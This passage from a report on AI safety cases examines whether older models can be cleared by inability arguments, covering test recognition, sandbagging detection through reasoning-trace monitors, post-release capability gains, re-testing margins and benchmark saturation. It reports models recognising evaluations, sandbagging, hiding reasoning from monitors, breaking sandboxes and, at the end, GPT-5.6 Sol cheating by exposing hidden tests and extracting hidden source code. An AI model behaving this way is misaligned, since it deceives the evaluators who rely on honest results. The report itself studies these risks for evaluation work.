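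The contest shows a problem for older models. Developers usually find it reassuring when a model makes the same mistakes as a weaker model they already trust. Cedar did this, and the testers recommended Cedar.

### How well models recognise tests

A model that sandbags on its own initiative has to notice that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by asking 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Its main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

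The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each family of closed models, the newest did best:

| Company | Scores, from the oldest model to the newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, tied for the lowest score, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89. Some of that difference may come from size, since Haiku is Anthropic's small model.

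A model can also show test awareness by saying that it thinks it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 20% of cases early in its training and in 80% by the end. They treat such figures as lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are better at recognizing when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covered 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness grew steadily with size, but it left out the Qwen family because of its anomalous results. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen and found no uniform trend across 11 models. In two of its three families, the evaluation-awareness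 signal sometimes weakened as the models grew.

Both studies looked inside the models for awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured how well open models could identify tests. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than chance, and the best model, with 14 billion, scored 0.714. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to the score. Training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17, so a small model may still recognize a test if its developer has trained it well.

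A model may also recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research withdrew its view that a correlation in its data was clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved honestly because it knew it was being tested. That case concerned deception, but the same caution applies to sandbagging. Li and colleagues asked models directly whether a transcript came from a test, and regard the answers as an upper limit on how often a model would notice unprompted.

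### Reasoning traces and a developer's assurances

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that plans to underperform may write the plan down in this reasoning trace. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using these traces to assess GPT-5. An automated review of the traces helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it caught many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading.

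METR gives more detail about the same method in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning:

- 31 came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, including 11 from an early version of the model.
- 20 came from tests of strategic subversion.
- 30 came from scenarios that tempt a model to do harm, such as blackmail.

METR's staff read the last group themselves and used a monitor based on GPT-5 for the other 51. The monitor flagged seven runs for possible sandbagging, and the staff judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier trial, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

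The 31 RE-Bench runs are the most relevant here because they measure ability. If a fraction *p* of such runs contained written plans to sandbag and the monitor caught 79% of those, the chance of finding none in 31 independent runs would be (1 − 0.79*p*)³¹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 12%. So METR's sample can't exclude occasional sandbagging on these tasks. But a model that sandbagged in only 12% of its attempts would lower its score only slightly, and the monitor would almost certainly have caught a model that sandbagged most of the time and wrote down its plans.

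That condition is harder to check than the numbers. The artificial examples may be easier to spot than real ones, and a model might underperform for no stated reason. METR's traces also covered only some of its ability tests, so METR could have missed sandbagging on the others. METR called its evidence weak and acknowledged that it might have found nothing even if the model had been sandbagging.

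The checklist covers some of what the traces can't show. METR sent it to OpenAI on 5 November and received the most important answers on 10 November. OpenAI stated that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities;
- it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces;
- the abilities that METR measured fitted the trend expected from the increase in training computing;
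- it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results;
- it had shared with METR any tool or method known to improve performance drastically.

METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. The second statement matters most for interpreting the traces. If a developer penalises a model for writing about sandbagging, the model might learn to sandbag without mentioning it in the trace. But even an honest "no" rules out only direct pressure, since other parts of the training could unintentionally have a similar effect.

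METR also relied on the trend in time horizons. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, so 2 hours 42 minutes was about what a modest improvement would produce. A model hiding a large advance would have had to underperform by just enough to get a normal-looking score. This is good evidence against a sudden jump, but it depends on the earlier models' scores being accurate.

By June 2026, METR (2026) had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR concluded that a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now includes guidance on whether a developer's training may suppress evidence of misalignment.

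### Whether older models are easier to test

A developer might argue that an older model's low scores are more trustworthy because the model isn't clever enough to fake them. To sandbag on its own initiative, a model must recognise the test, have some reason to do badly, fail in a believable way and keep the plan out of its reasoning. A weak model is likely to fail at one of these steps. METR used this argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it thought was too unreliable on long tasks for sophisticated sabotage. It also cited research showing that even frontier models were bad at hiding complex reasoning from monitors.

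The argument is plausible, but it also infers inability from failed tests. The developer concludes that a model can't deceive its testers because it didn't show the necessary skills when tested, and those tests have elicitation problems too. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could underestimate a model's ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08, which is more than the 0.05 difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models they tested. They also assumed that the models answered honestly about whether they had recognised a test, and they note that nobody has checked this.

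This circularity is a smaller problem for very weak models. If a model has fewer than 2 billion parameters, can barely tell a test from a real conversation and does badly even on harmless tasks, it is unlikely to be a skilled deceiver. But many of the models that developers want to clear are much stronger. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest recognition scores in Li and colleagues' comparison, and it still scored far above chance.

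The argument also covers only models that sandbag on their own initiative. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer could cause hidden underperformance by accident, for example by removing dangerous knowledge only superficially, or by training away open refusals but leaving less visible ones. A dishonest developer could also deliberately train a model to underperform. The model doesn't need to be aware of this or scheme in either case. Oak did badly on cybersecurity challenges when its tool descriptions were indented by the usual four spaces, and well when they were indented by two. A model from 2020 could in principle have learned such a simple rule.

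An older model's low test awareness is a reason to worry less about strategic deception, but the developer should still follow Clymer and colleagues' advice and train the model on demonstrations before trusting its failures. This training takes far less effort than OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, and it also helps with ordinary weaknesses in prompting. The main drawback is that someone has to produce the demonstrations, which is easy for a multiple-choice question but much harder for a long attack on a simulated network.

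## How long the verdict on an old model lasts

A test result describes what people could do with a model on the day of the test. After release the weights stay the same unless someone retrains them, but users find better prompts, connect the model to new tools and run it for longer. The persistence premise is that none of this will raise the model's capabilities past the dangerous level while it is still in use. This premise is hardest to defend for older models, because their original tests may be years out of date.

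### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of such improvements comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted a common unit for techniques that help on different tests, since ten extra points in mathematics and ten in general knowledge aren't comparable. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. The calculation has four steps:

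1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure the score *p\** of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that would produce *p\** without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. They mostly looked for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts and mathematics, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. The tools made no significant difference in translation.

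| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Toolformer | Over 20 for facts and mathematics, 1 for translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
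| LATS (agent software) | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5, and the one-time cost was typically below 1% of the original training cost. They estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be about $500,000, which far more people can afford.

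The individual figures are rough. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does best, and a high gain can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on that benchmark. The figure for step-by-step reasoning came from a set of models, the largest of which was undertrained for its size, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer models. They are more confident in the overall pattern that cheap techniques can match a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in training compute on particular tasks.

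### Better software and new tools

An old model can overtake a newer one, as GPT-3.5 did in 2023. In results from March, it solved 48.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with a plain prompt. By October, it solved 86.9% using LATS, software that has a model test its code, reflect on its mistakes and search among alternatives. GPT-4 averaged 79% with a plain prompt, according to figures collected by Lifland, Becker and Campos in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. If a developer had called GPT-3.5 safe because it programmed worse than plain GPT-4, that argument would have failed within seven months. GPT-4 still did better when both models used LATS, solving 94.4% of the problems.

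More elaborate software doesn't always help, though. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with two specialised ones, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Neither did better than the defaults, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of the defaults, ReAct, simply has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. If the original testers already used competent software, better software may improve an old model's results less than GPT-3.5's history suggests.

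New tools are harder to account for, because they can add tasks that the original tests didn't cover. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built from several copies of GPT-4 that could search the web, read hardware manuals and send instructions to a laboratory robot. When asked to synthesise ibuprofen, it could look up the chemistry, develop a procedure and write the robot's code. The compute-equivalent gain is meaningless here, since no amount of training would let a model handle liquids without a robot.

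### More computing per answer

A model can also become more dangerous as it gets cheaper to run. In *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. At the frontier, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

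AISI and the security company Irregular found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens (AISI, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, March 2026). A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If token prices fell by a factor of ten, an attacker could make ten such runs for the original price of one.

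Testers could have used those tokens at the start, so part of the gain reflects an elicitation failure. But many evaluations used much smaller token budgets, and AISI says this rarely mattered until late 2025, because models soon got stuck however long they ran.

Older models gain less from extra computing than newer ones do, which helps the case for deploying them. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, stopped improving within the 100-million-token limit, apparently because it had reached the end of its ability. But on a set of 71 shorter cyber challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, including the oldest, o3, from April 2025.

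The benefit also depends on the subject. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. However, McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of the problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points on a software-engineering benchmark, and a far larger increase added the same on a medical one. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Extra computing should therefore be a bigger worry for cyberattacks than for biology, where a mistake in a protocol may show up only in the laboratory.

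### Further training and stronger partners

In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), researchers retrained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on synthetic records of agents working on security challenges. Its success rate on a standard set of hacking challenges rose from 2.0% to 7.7% on the first attempt, and from 3.0% to 9.6% with two attempts. The retrained model still failed most of the challenges, but a developer with a 5% limit would have cleared the original model and not the retrained one.

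This kind of improvement can be very cheap. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved a hacking agent's performance by more than 40% relative to its starting point with eight hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip, or the equivalent. That would cost $24 at a rental price of $3 an hour. They argue that hacking suits such efforts well because attackers have a financial motive and can easily check whether an attack worked.

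Occasionally a new training method brings a large gain at once. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that training models to reason at length improved them about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold increase. The estimate comes from comparing successive commercial models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so other changes between them may have contributed.

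Stronger models can also help by teaching weaker ones. The last row of the table above refers to Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that roughly matched ChatGPT in many domains after training on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This method helps older and smaller models, which get better teachers with every new release. Davidson and colleagues point out that it can't improve the largest models, because they have no better teacher. An attacker can also use a stronger closed model alongside an older open one, and OpenAI declined to test this combination for gpt-oss.

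### When the margin runs out

To turn all this into an expiry date, a developer needs a yearly rate of improvement. Lifland and colleagues made a very rough attempt at one, using techniques published between 2020 and 2023. They couldn't simply multiply the gains, because many techniques do the same job. So they grouped the techniques into five types, ranked the types by gain, and counted each at a steeper discount than the one before:

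total gain = *C*₀ × *C*₁^0.6 × *C*₂^0.36 × *C*₃^0.216 × *C*₄^0.13

*C*₀ is the largest gain and *C*₄ the smallest. With the researchers' figures for October 2023, the formula gives a total of about 45,000, while plain multiplication would give 860 million. The total grew about tenfold a year, but changing the discount moved this estimate to between fourfold and fortyfold. The researchers ask readers not to take the number too seriously.

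In the following example, all the numbers are invented except the three yearly rates. A developer clears a model on 1 January 2026 because it scores 30% on a test of laboratory protocols, below the limit of 45%. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 percentage points to the score on this test. The 15-point margin therefore corresponds to 1.5 tenfold increases, or about 32 times the compute.

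| Assumed gain per year | How long the margin lasts | Date on which it is spent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.5 years | July 2028 |
| 10 times | 1.5 years | July 2027 |
| 40 times | 11 months | December 2026 |

Sampling error shortens these periods. If the test had only 100 questions, the model's true score could be as high as about 38%, which would halve the margin. At tenfold growth a year, the remaining margin would be gone by October 2026.

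Diminishing returns make an old model's safety margin last longer. Lifland and colleagues say it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2, from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming without retraining it from scratch, so there must be a ceiling on such improvement. If improvement starts at a rate of *r* tenfold increases a year and slows towards a total of *K*, the gain after *t* years is *K*(1 − e^(−*rt*/*K*)). With *r* = 1 and a ceiling of a hundredfold (*K* = 2), a 32-fold margin lasts 2.8 years. If the ceiling is below 32-fold, improvement never uses up the margin. The ceiling matters more than the exact yearly rate, but nobody seems to know where it is for a given model and a given dangerous skill.

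### Served models and published weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tolerate a wrong verdict for a while, because it can watch how people use the model, test it again, add filters, limit access or withdraw it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such monitoring reduces the need for a large margin, because the developer can block a risky use when it appears.

Nobody can recall published weights. If a new technique makes an open model dangerous three years after release, the developer can warn people and hold back its next model, but existing copies will keep working. Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open model, so Lifland and colleagues want risk assessments for open, stolen and leaked models to account for future improvements.

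In the example, a developer that re-tests its served model every six months and needs three more months to act has to allow for nine months of improvement. That takes 7.5 points at tenfold a year and 12 points at fortyfold, so the 15-point margin is enough in both cases. If the developer published the weights and expected people to use them for five years, it would need a margin of 50 points at tenfold a year. This is more than the limit itself, so even a model that scored zero would fail. The developer could justify publishing a model only by arguing that there is a ceiling on improvement. With a ceiling of a hundredfold, it would need a margin of 20 points, and this model, at 30%, would still be too capable to publish.

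### Margins and re-testing

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best techniques available, treating the result as a lower bound, and triggering protective measures well before the model reaches the dangerous level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. Such a buffer is easy to apply, but its size is a guess unless the developer has some estimate of how much the model could still improve.

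Under the Frontier Measures in METR's draft template, a developer repeats the full evaluation at least every six months to catch improvements made after training. It also evaluates any new model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated (effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware). If techniques alone produced a tenfold gain each year, they would produce a fourfold gain in about seven months, which is close to the six-month interval.

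But the six-month rule applies only to the full evaluation, which a model skips if it stays below the benchmark limits. The template sets no interval for repeating the benchmarks on a model already released. The EU Code leaves a similar gap, because its six-monthly report covers only a developer's most capable models, although the developer must keep monitoring the others. A developer that clears an old model on benchmarks should therefore set its own re-test date, based on how far the model scored below the limits.

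A re-test needs current software, tools and training methods, and a budget large enough that more tokens no longer help. AISI is trying to define such "minimum informative budgets". Repeating the original test with the same questions and prompt would produce the same score, apart from chance, because the weights haven't changed. Re-testing on a fixed schedule can also miss a sudden advance. If reasoning training really gave a tenfold gain, it could have used up most of a modest margin between two tests, so an important new technique should trigger its own re-test.

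A developer with many old models on sale may prefer to re-test only the newest and assume that the others are weaker. METR's template allows a model's general ability to be compared with that of a model that has already been fully evaluated. The inference is usually fair, but AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Re-testing the old model on the few tasks that matter most for an attack would take little work and reduce the risk of wrongly assuming it is weaker.

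### Years of use without a disaster

Defenders of an old model can reply that millions of people have used it for years and nothing terrible has happened. This is strong evidence against common harms, but much weaker evidence against rare catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would have a 95% chance of causing visible harm in any given year. Two years without visible harm would lower the 5% to about 0.01%. If a dangerous model would instead have only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, two years without one would lower the 5% only to 4.1%.

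A developer with no other evidence can conclude even less from the zero-failure formula. If catastrophes occur independently at a constant rate, *T* years without one rule out, at the 95% level, only rates above about 3/*T* a year. After two years, the limit is about 1.5 catastrophes a year. Showing from the record alone that the rate is below one in a thousand years would take about 3,000 years of use without a catastrophe. Pooling the records of fifty similar models, each used for two years without a catastrophe, would lower the limit to about 0.03 a year, but only if the models were all equally risky.

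The record also reflects how people used the model in the past. Users in 2024 didn't have the agent software of 2026, and most of them weren't trying to build weapons. Those who were may have chosen a stronger model, or may not have thought of the method that would work. If the model's weights are open, failed attempts may have left no record.

Some of these weaknesses are smaller for a served model, because the developer can look at attempts as well as disasters. If the developer finds in its logs that skilled people have repeatedly tried and failed to use the model for an attack, that is much better evidence than a lack of reported disasters. Long use also gives people time to discover what the model can do. If a two-year-old model still fails when testers apply everything users have learned since its release, it probably has less room to improve than it had then, so the new verdict should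 last longer than the first.

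## Why the argument fails for capable and useful models

Re-testing can confirm that a weak model still fails dangerous-capability tests, but the argument is harder to make for each stronger model. Developers build new models to be better at the work customers pay for, and some of that work consists of tasks the model must fail for the argument to hold.

### What customers want and what the tests measure

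Mozilla uses Claude models to find security flaws in its Firefox browser so that its engineers can fix them. An attacker would start by looking for the same flaws, so when Anthropic advertises this skill, it is advertising what dangerous-capability tests exist to detect. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A Mozilla engineer says in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results.

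Biology has the same problem. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench measure how well a model can explain why an experiment failed, an ability that is also valuable to a vaccine laboratory.

Because dangerous skills are so hard to separate from useful ones, developers try to distinguish between users or requests instead. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is widely available and blocks high-risk cyber requests and most biology research, while Mythos 5.2 has looser filters and is available mainly to organisations Anthropic has approved. The filters also block a lot of harmless work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier version by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though it still barred work in virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked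 about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1.

OpenAI faced the same trade-off with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The company acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### How closely hazard follows general ability

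In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the link between general ability and hazardous knowledge. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. As their measure of general ability, they used the weighted sum of scores that varied most across the models, which accounted for 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this measure and by their results on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

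| Subject of the WMDP questions | Correlation with training compute | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biology | −91.1% | −87.5% |
| Cyberattack | −85.7% | −86.0% |
| Chemistry | −83.0% | −81.1% |

The figures are negative because Ren and colleagues scored WMDP so that a higher number meant a safer model. More capable models knew more hazardous material, and the correlation was strong. It was stronger than the 77.7% correlation between general ability and scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

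The sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, and a range that wide makes high correlations easier to get. Among models of nearly equal ability, the ranking would be less predictable. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) also points out that WMDP mainly tests knowledge and gives little evidence of whether a model can carry out a procedure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that accuracy on written tests may not predict performance in a laboratory.

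The correlation between general skill and hazardous knowledge supports METR's use of limits on general benchmarks, which helps developers of weak models. It also means that a strong model will usually have hazardous knowledge unless its developer does something to prevent it.

Newer measurements mostly agree. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) compares Nova Premier with Nova Pro, a weaker model in the same family. Premier scored higher on all four biological and chemical tests, by 2 points on WMDP's biology questions, 3 on its chemistry questions, and wider margins on the two more procedural tests. In cybersecurity, Premier did better than Pro on tests of knowledge but not on capture-the-flag challenges.

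*FUSE* compared models' accuracy on its full bank of 3,773 science questions with their accuracy on a subset of 138 that bear more directly on misuse. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, had the largest drop, at 16.8 points, but Kimi K3, a much newer open model, also scored 14.8 points lower on the subset. A high score in general science therefore overstates how much a model knows about weapons. A developer could use that gap to argue that a model that is good at science is still below a threshold, but only with a test that measures hazardous knowledge separately.

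### Training a model to lack one skill

The most direct way to make a capable model fail such a test is to keep the dangerous material out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on open-weight models and found that filtering out documents related to biological threats brought them down to chance level on questions without answer options, while barely affecting their general knowledge. Unlike a refusal, this is a real inability, so the developer can use it in the argument even if the model is strong in other ways.

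Filtering also seems hard to undo. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which attackers needed orders of magnitude more compute to restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning. The paper set out to measure whether this also holds for models trained on biological sequences, which it says nobody had yet established. That uncertainty matters because filtering may be most useful for sequence models.

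Filtering the training data only removes knowledge the model would have learned from it. A user can restore at least some of that knowledge by pasting a paper into the prompt or giving the model a search tool. Filtering also works better for some skills than for others. Few customers need a model that knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous. But programmers need a model that understands why code breaks, and it is hard to see which documents a developer could remove to keep the model from learning to find security flaws while preserving that understanding.

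*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering is hard when the same information has good and bad uses. It suggests that a developer could offer the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could add the missing material back without training from scratch, though this would still be expensive for an attacker. The inability argument would then cover only the public model, and the developer would need a different argument for the trusted users' model.

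Some evidence suggests that commercial developers can hold back a skill without filtering it out entirely. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, matched the more expensive Fable 5 on many evaluations. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the model's system card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the model's relative weakness in cyberattack and biological threats partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in its system card. So a model can be nearly as useful as a stronger one and noticeably less dangerous, but that doesn't put it below a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

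### The thresholds that models crossed

The argument has weakened quickly since 2024, when developers first began to lose low benchmark scores as evidence of safety. GPQA's questions were designed to be hard to answer with a search engine, but models reached human level within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024, includes ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols. By September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on this task, close to the 79% scored by human experts. Neither result showed that a model was dangerous, but developers had been using both benchmarks to judge biological risk and could no longer point to a large gap between models and experts.

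Then developers began to change how they classified their models:

| Date | Model | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic can't rule out the ASL-3 threshold for biological weapons |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treats it as High in biology |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treats it as High in cybersecurity |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic treats it as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons |
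| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI judges it Critical in cybersecurity |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave meaningful help with a biological weapon, even after uplift trials, expert red-teaming, virology tasks and several other tests. It didn't claim to have shown that the model could give such help. But under a policy that puts the burden of proof on the developer, this uncertainty meant Anthropic could no longer rely on the inability argument for that threshold.

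OpenAI's first two decisions were similar. OpenAI says its models were approaching the High threshold in biology in June 2025, when it set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. The next month, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution. It later did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

In August 2026, OpenAI said only that Astra might reach the Critical level. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that it did. According to OpenAI, this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can therefore no longer argue that Astra is safe because it is incapable of serious cyberattacks.

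The consequences are also stricter. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't sell a model at High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model at Critical needs such safeguards even during development. OpenAI still released Astra two days after announcing the classification. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened the model's protections first.

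### When a test has no hard tasks left

Claude Opus 4 did not fail its dangerous-capability tests clearly enough to rule out those capabilities. Other models have done so well on a test that it can no longer measure how capable they are, which researchers call saturation. METR's time horizon illustrates how this happens. It is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that a model completes half the time.

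To estimate a time horizon, METR first times skilled people on a range of tasks. For the original version, it used 170 tasks that took from a few seconds to eight hours, as emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The curve has the form

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*),

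where *t* is the human time, *H* is the time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is one half.

Estimating a model's time horizon requires long tasks that the model fails. Suppose the longest tasks in a test are five 16-hour tasks, and *b* is 1. On average, a model with a 12-hour horizon would solve about two of the five, one with a 60-hour horizon about four, and one with a 200-hour horizon between four and five. Evaluators may be able to tell the first model from the other two, but they can't tell the 60-hour model from the 200-hour one. Understanding AI's discussion of METR's work says the method relies on bracketing a model between tasks it can do and tasks it can't.

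METR's tests could not put a firm upper bound on the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, because it succeeded on over 80% of the tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that extended to 60 hours. The lower bound was much firmer because the test contained plenty of shorter tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticizes METR's chart for cutting off the top of this interval, which made it hard to see that the model could be far ahead of the trend. A safety argument depends on the upper bound, and a developer could not have used this result to show that the model couldn't do a week's work unaided.

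METR had only just expanded the test, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that even the new version was nearly saturated and that the method would need longer tasks. Forecasts also fell behind. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee found that the software engineering forecasts she had made for 2026 on 14 January already looked much too conservative by the following month.

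Anthropic had the same trouble with its own tests of AI research. For earlier models, the tests had been enough to rule out ASL-4, a level that included the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests, so Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do that job, and they said no. The researchers knew the work better than a benchmark's author would, but they worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and outsiders can't repeat the survey to check the answer.

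Saturation came earlier in cybersecurity. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. By the end of 2025, the company considered these benchmarks useless. Slater sells security testing, so he has a commercial interest in saying so. He also said that the old benchmarks test only the basics, and that a model that masters them may still be unable to do something dangerous in a real environment. Once a model saturates these benchmarks, its developer can no longer tell from them whether it is dangerous.

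In a personal forecast in early 2026, a METR researcher expected that, if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on any benchmark from 2026 or earlier would rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The forecast is only about frontier models. A benchmark that Claude Opus 4.6 has saturated can still show that a much weaker model fails, as long as the tasks are still relevant to an attacker.

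In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested that companies base shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight, on average (a geometric mean), has a perplexity of 8. No model is likely to reach the best possible value of 1, because text is never completely predictable, so perplexity can still measure improvement after models have answered every question on a test.

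Perplexity has serious drawbacks as a measure for the inability argument. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also measures general ability, not any particular danger. Under a threshold based on it, a model with filtered biology data would be treated much like one without the filter, so a developer would get little credit for removing the dangerous skill.

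### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three estimates that it couldn't reconcile. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In some runs, it used intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count these runs.

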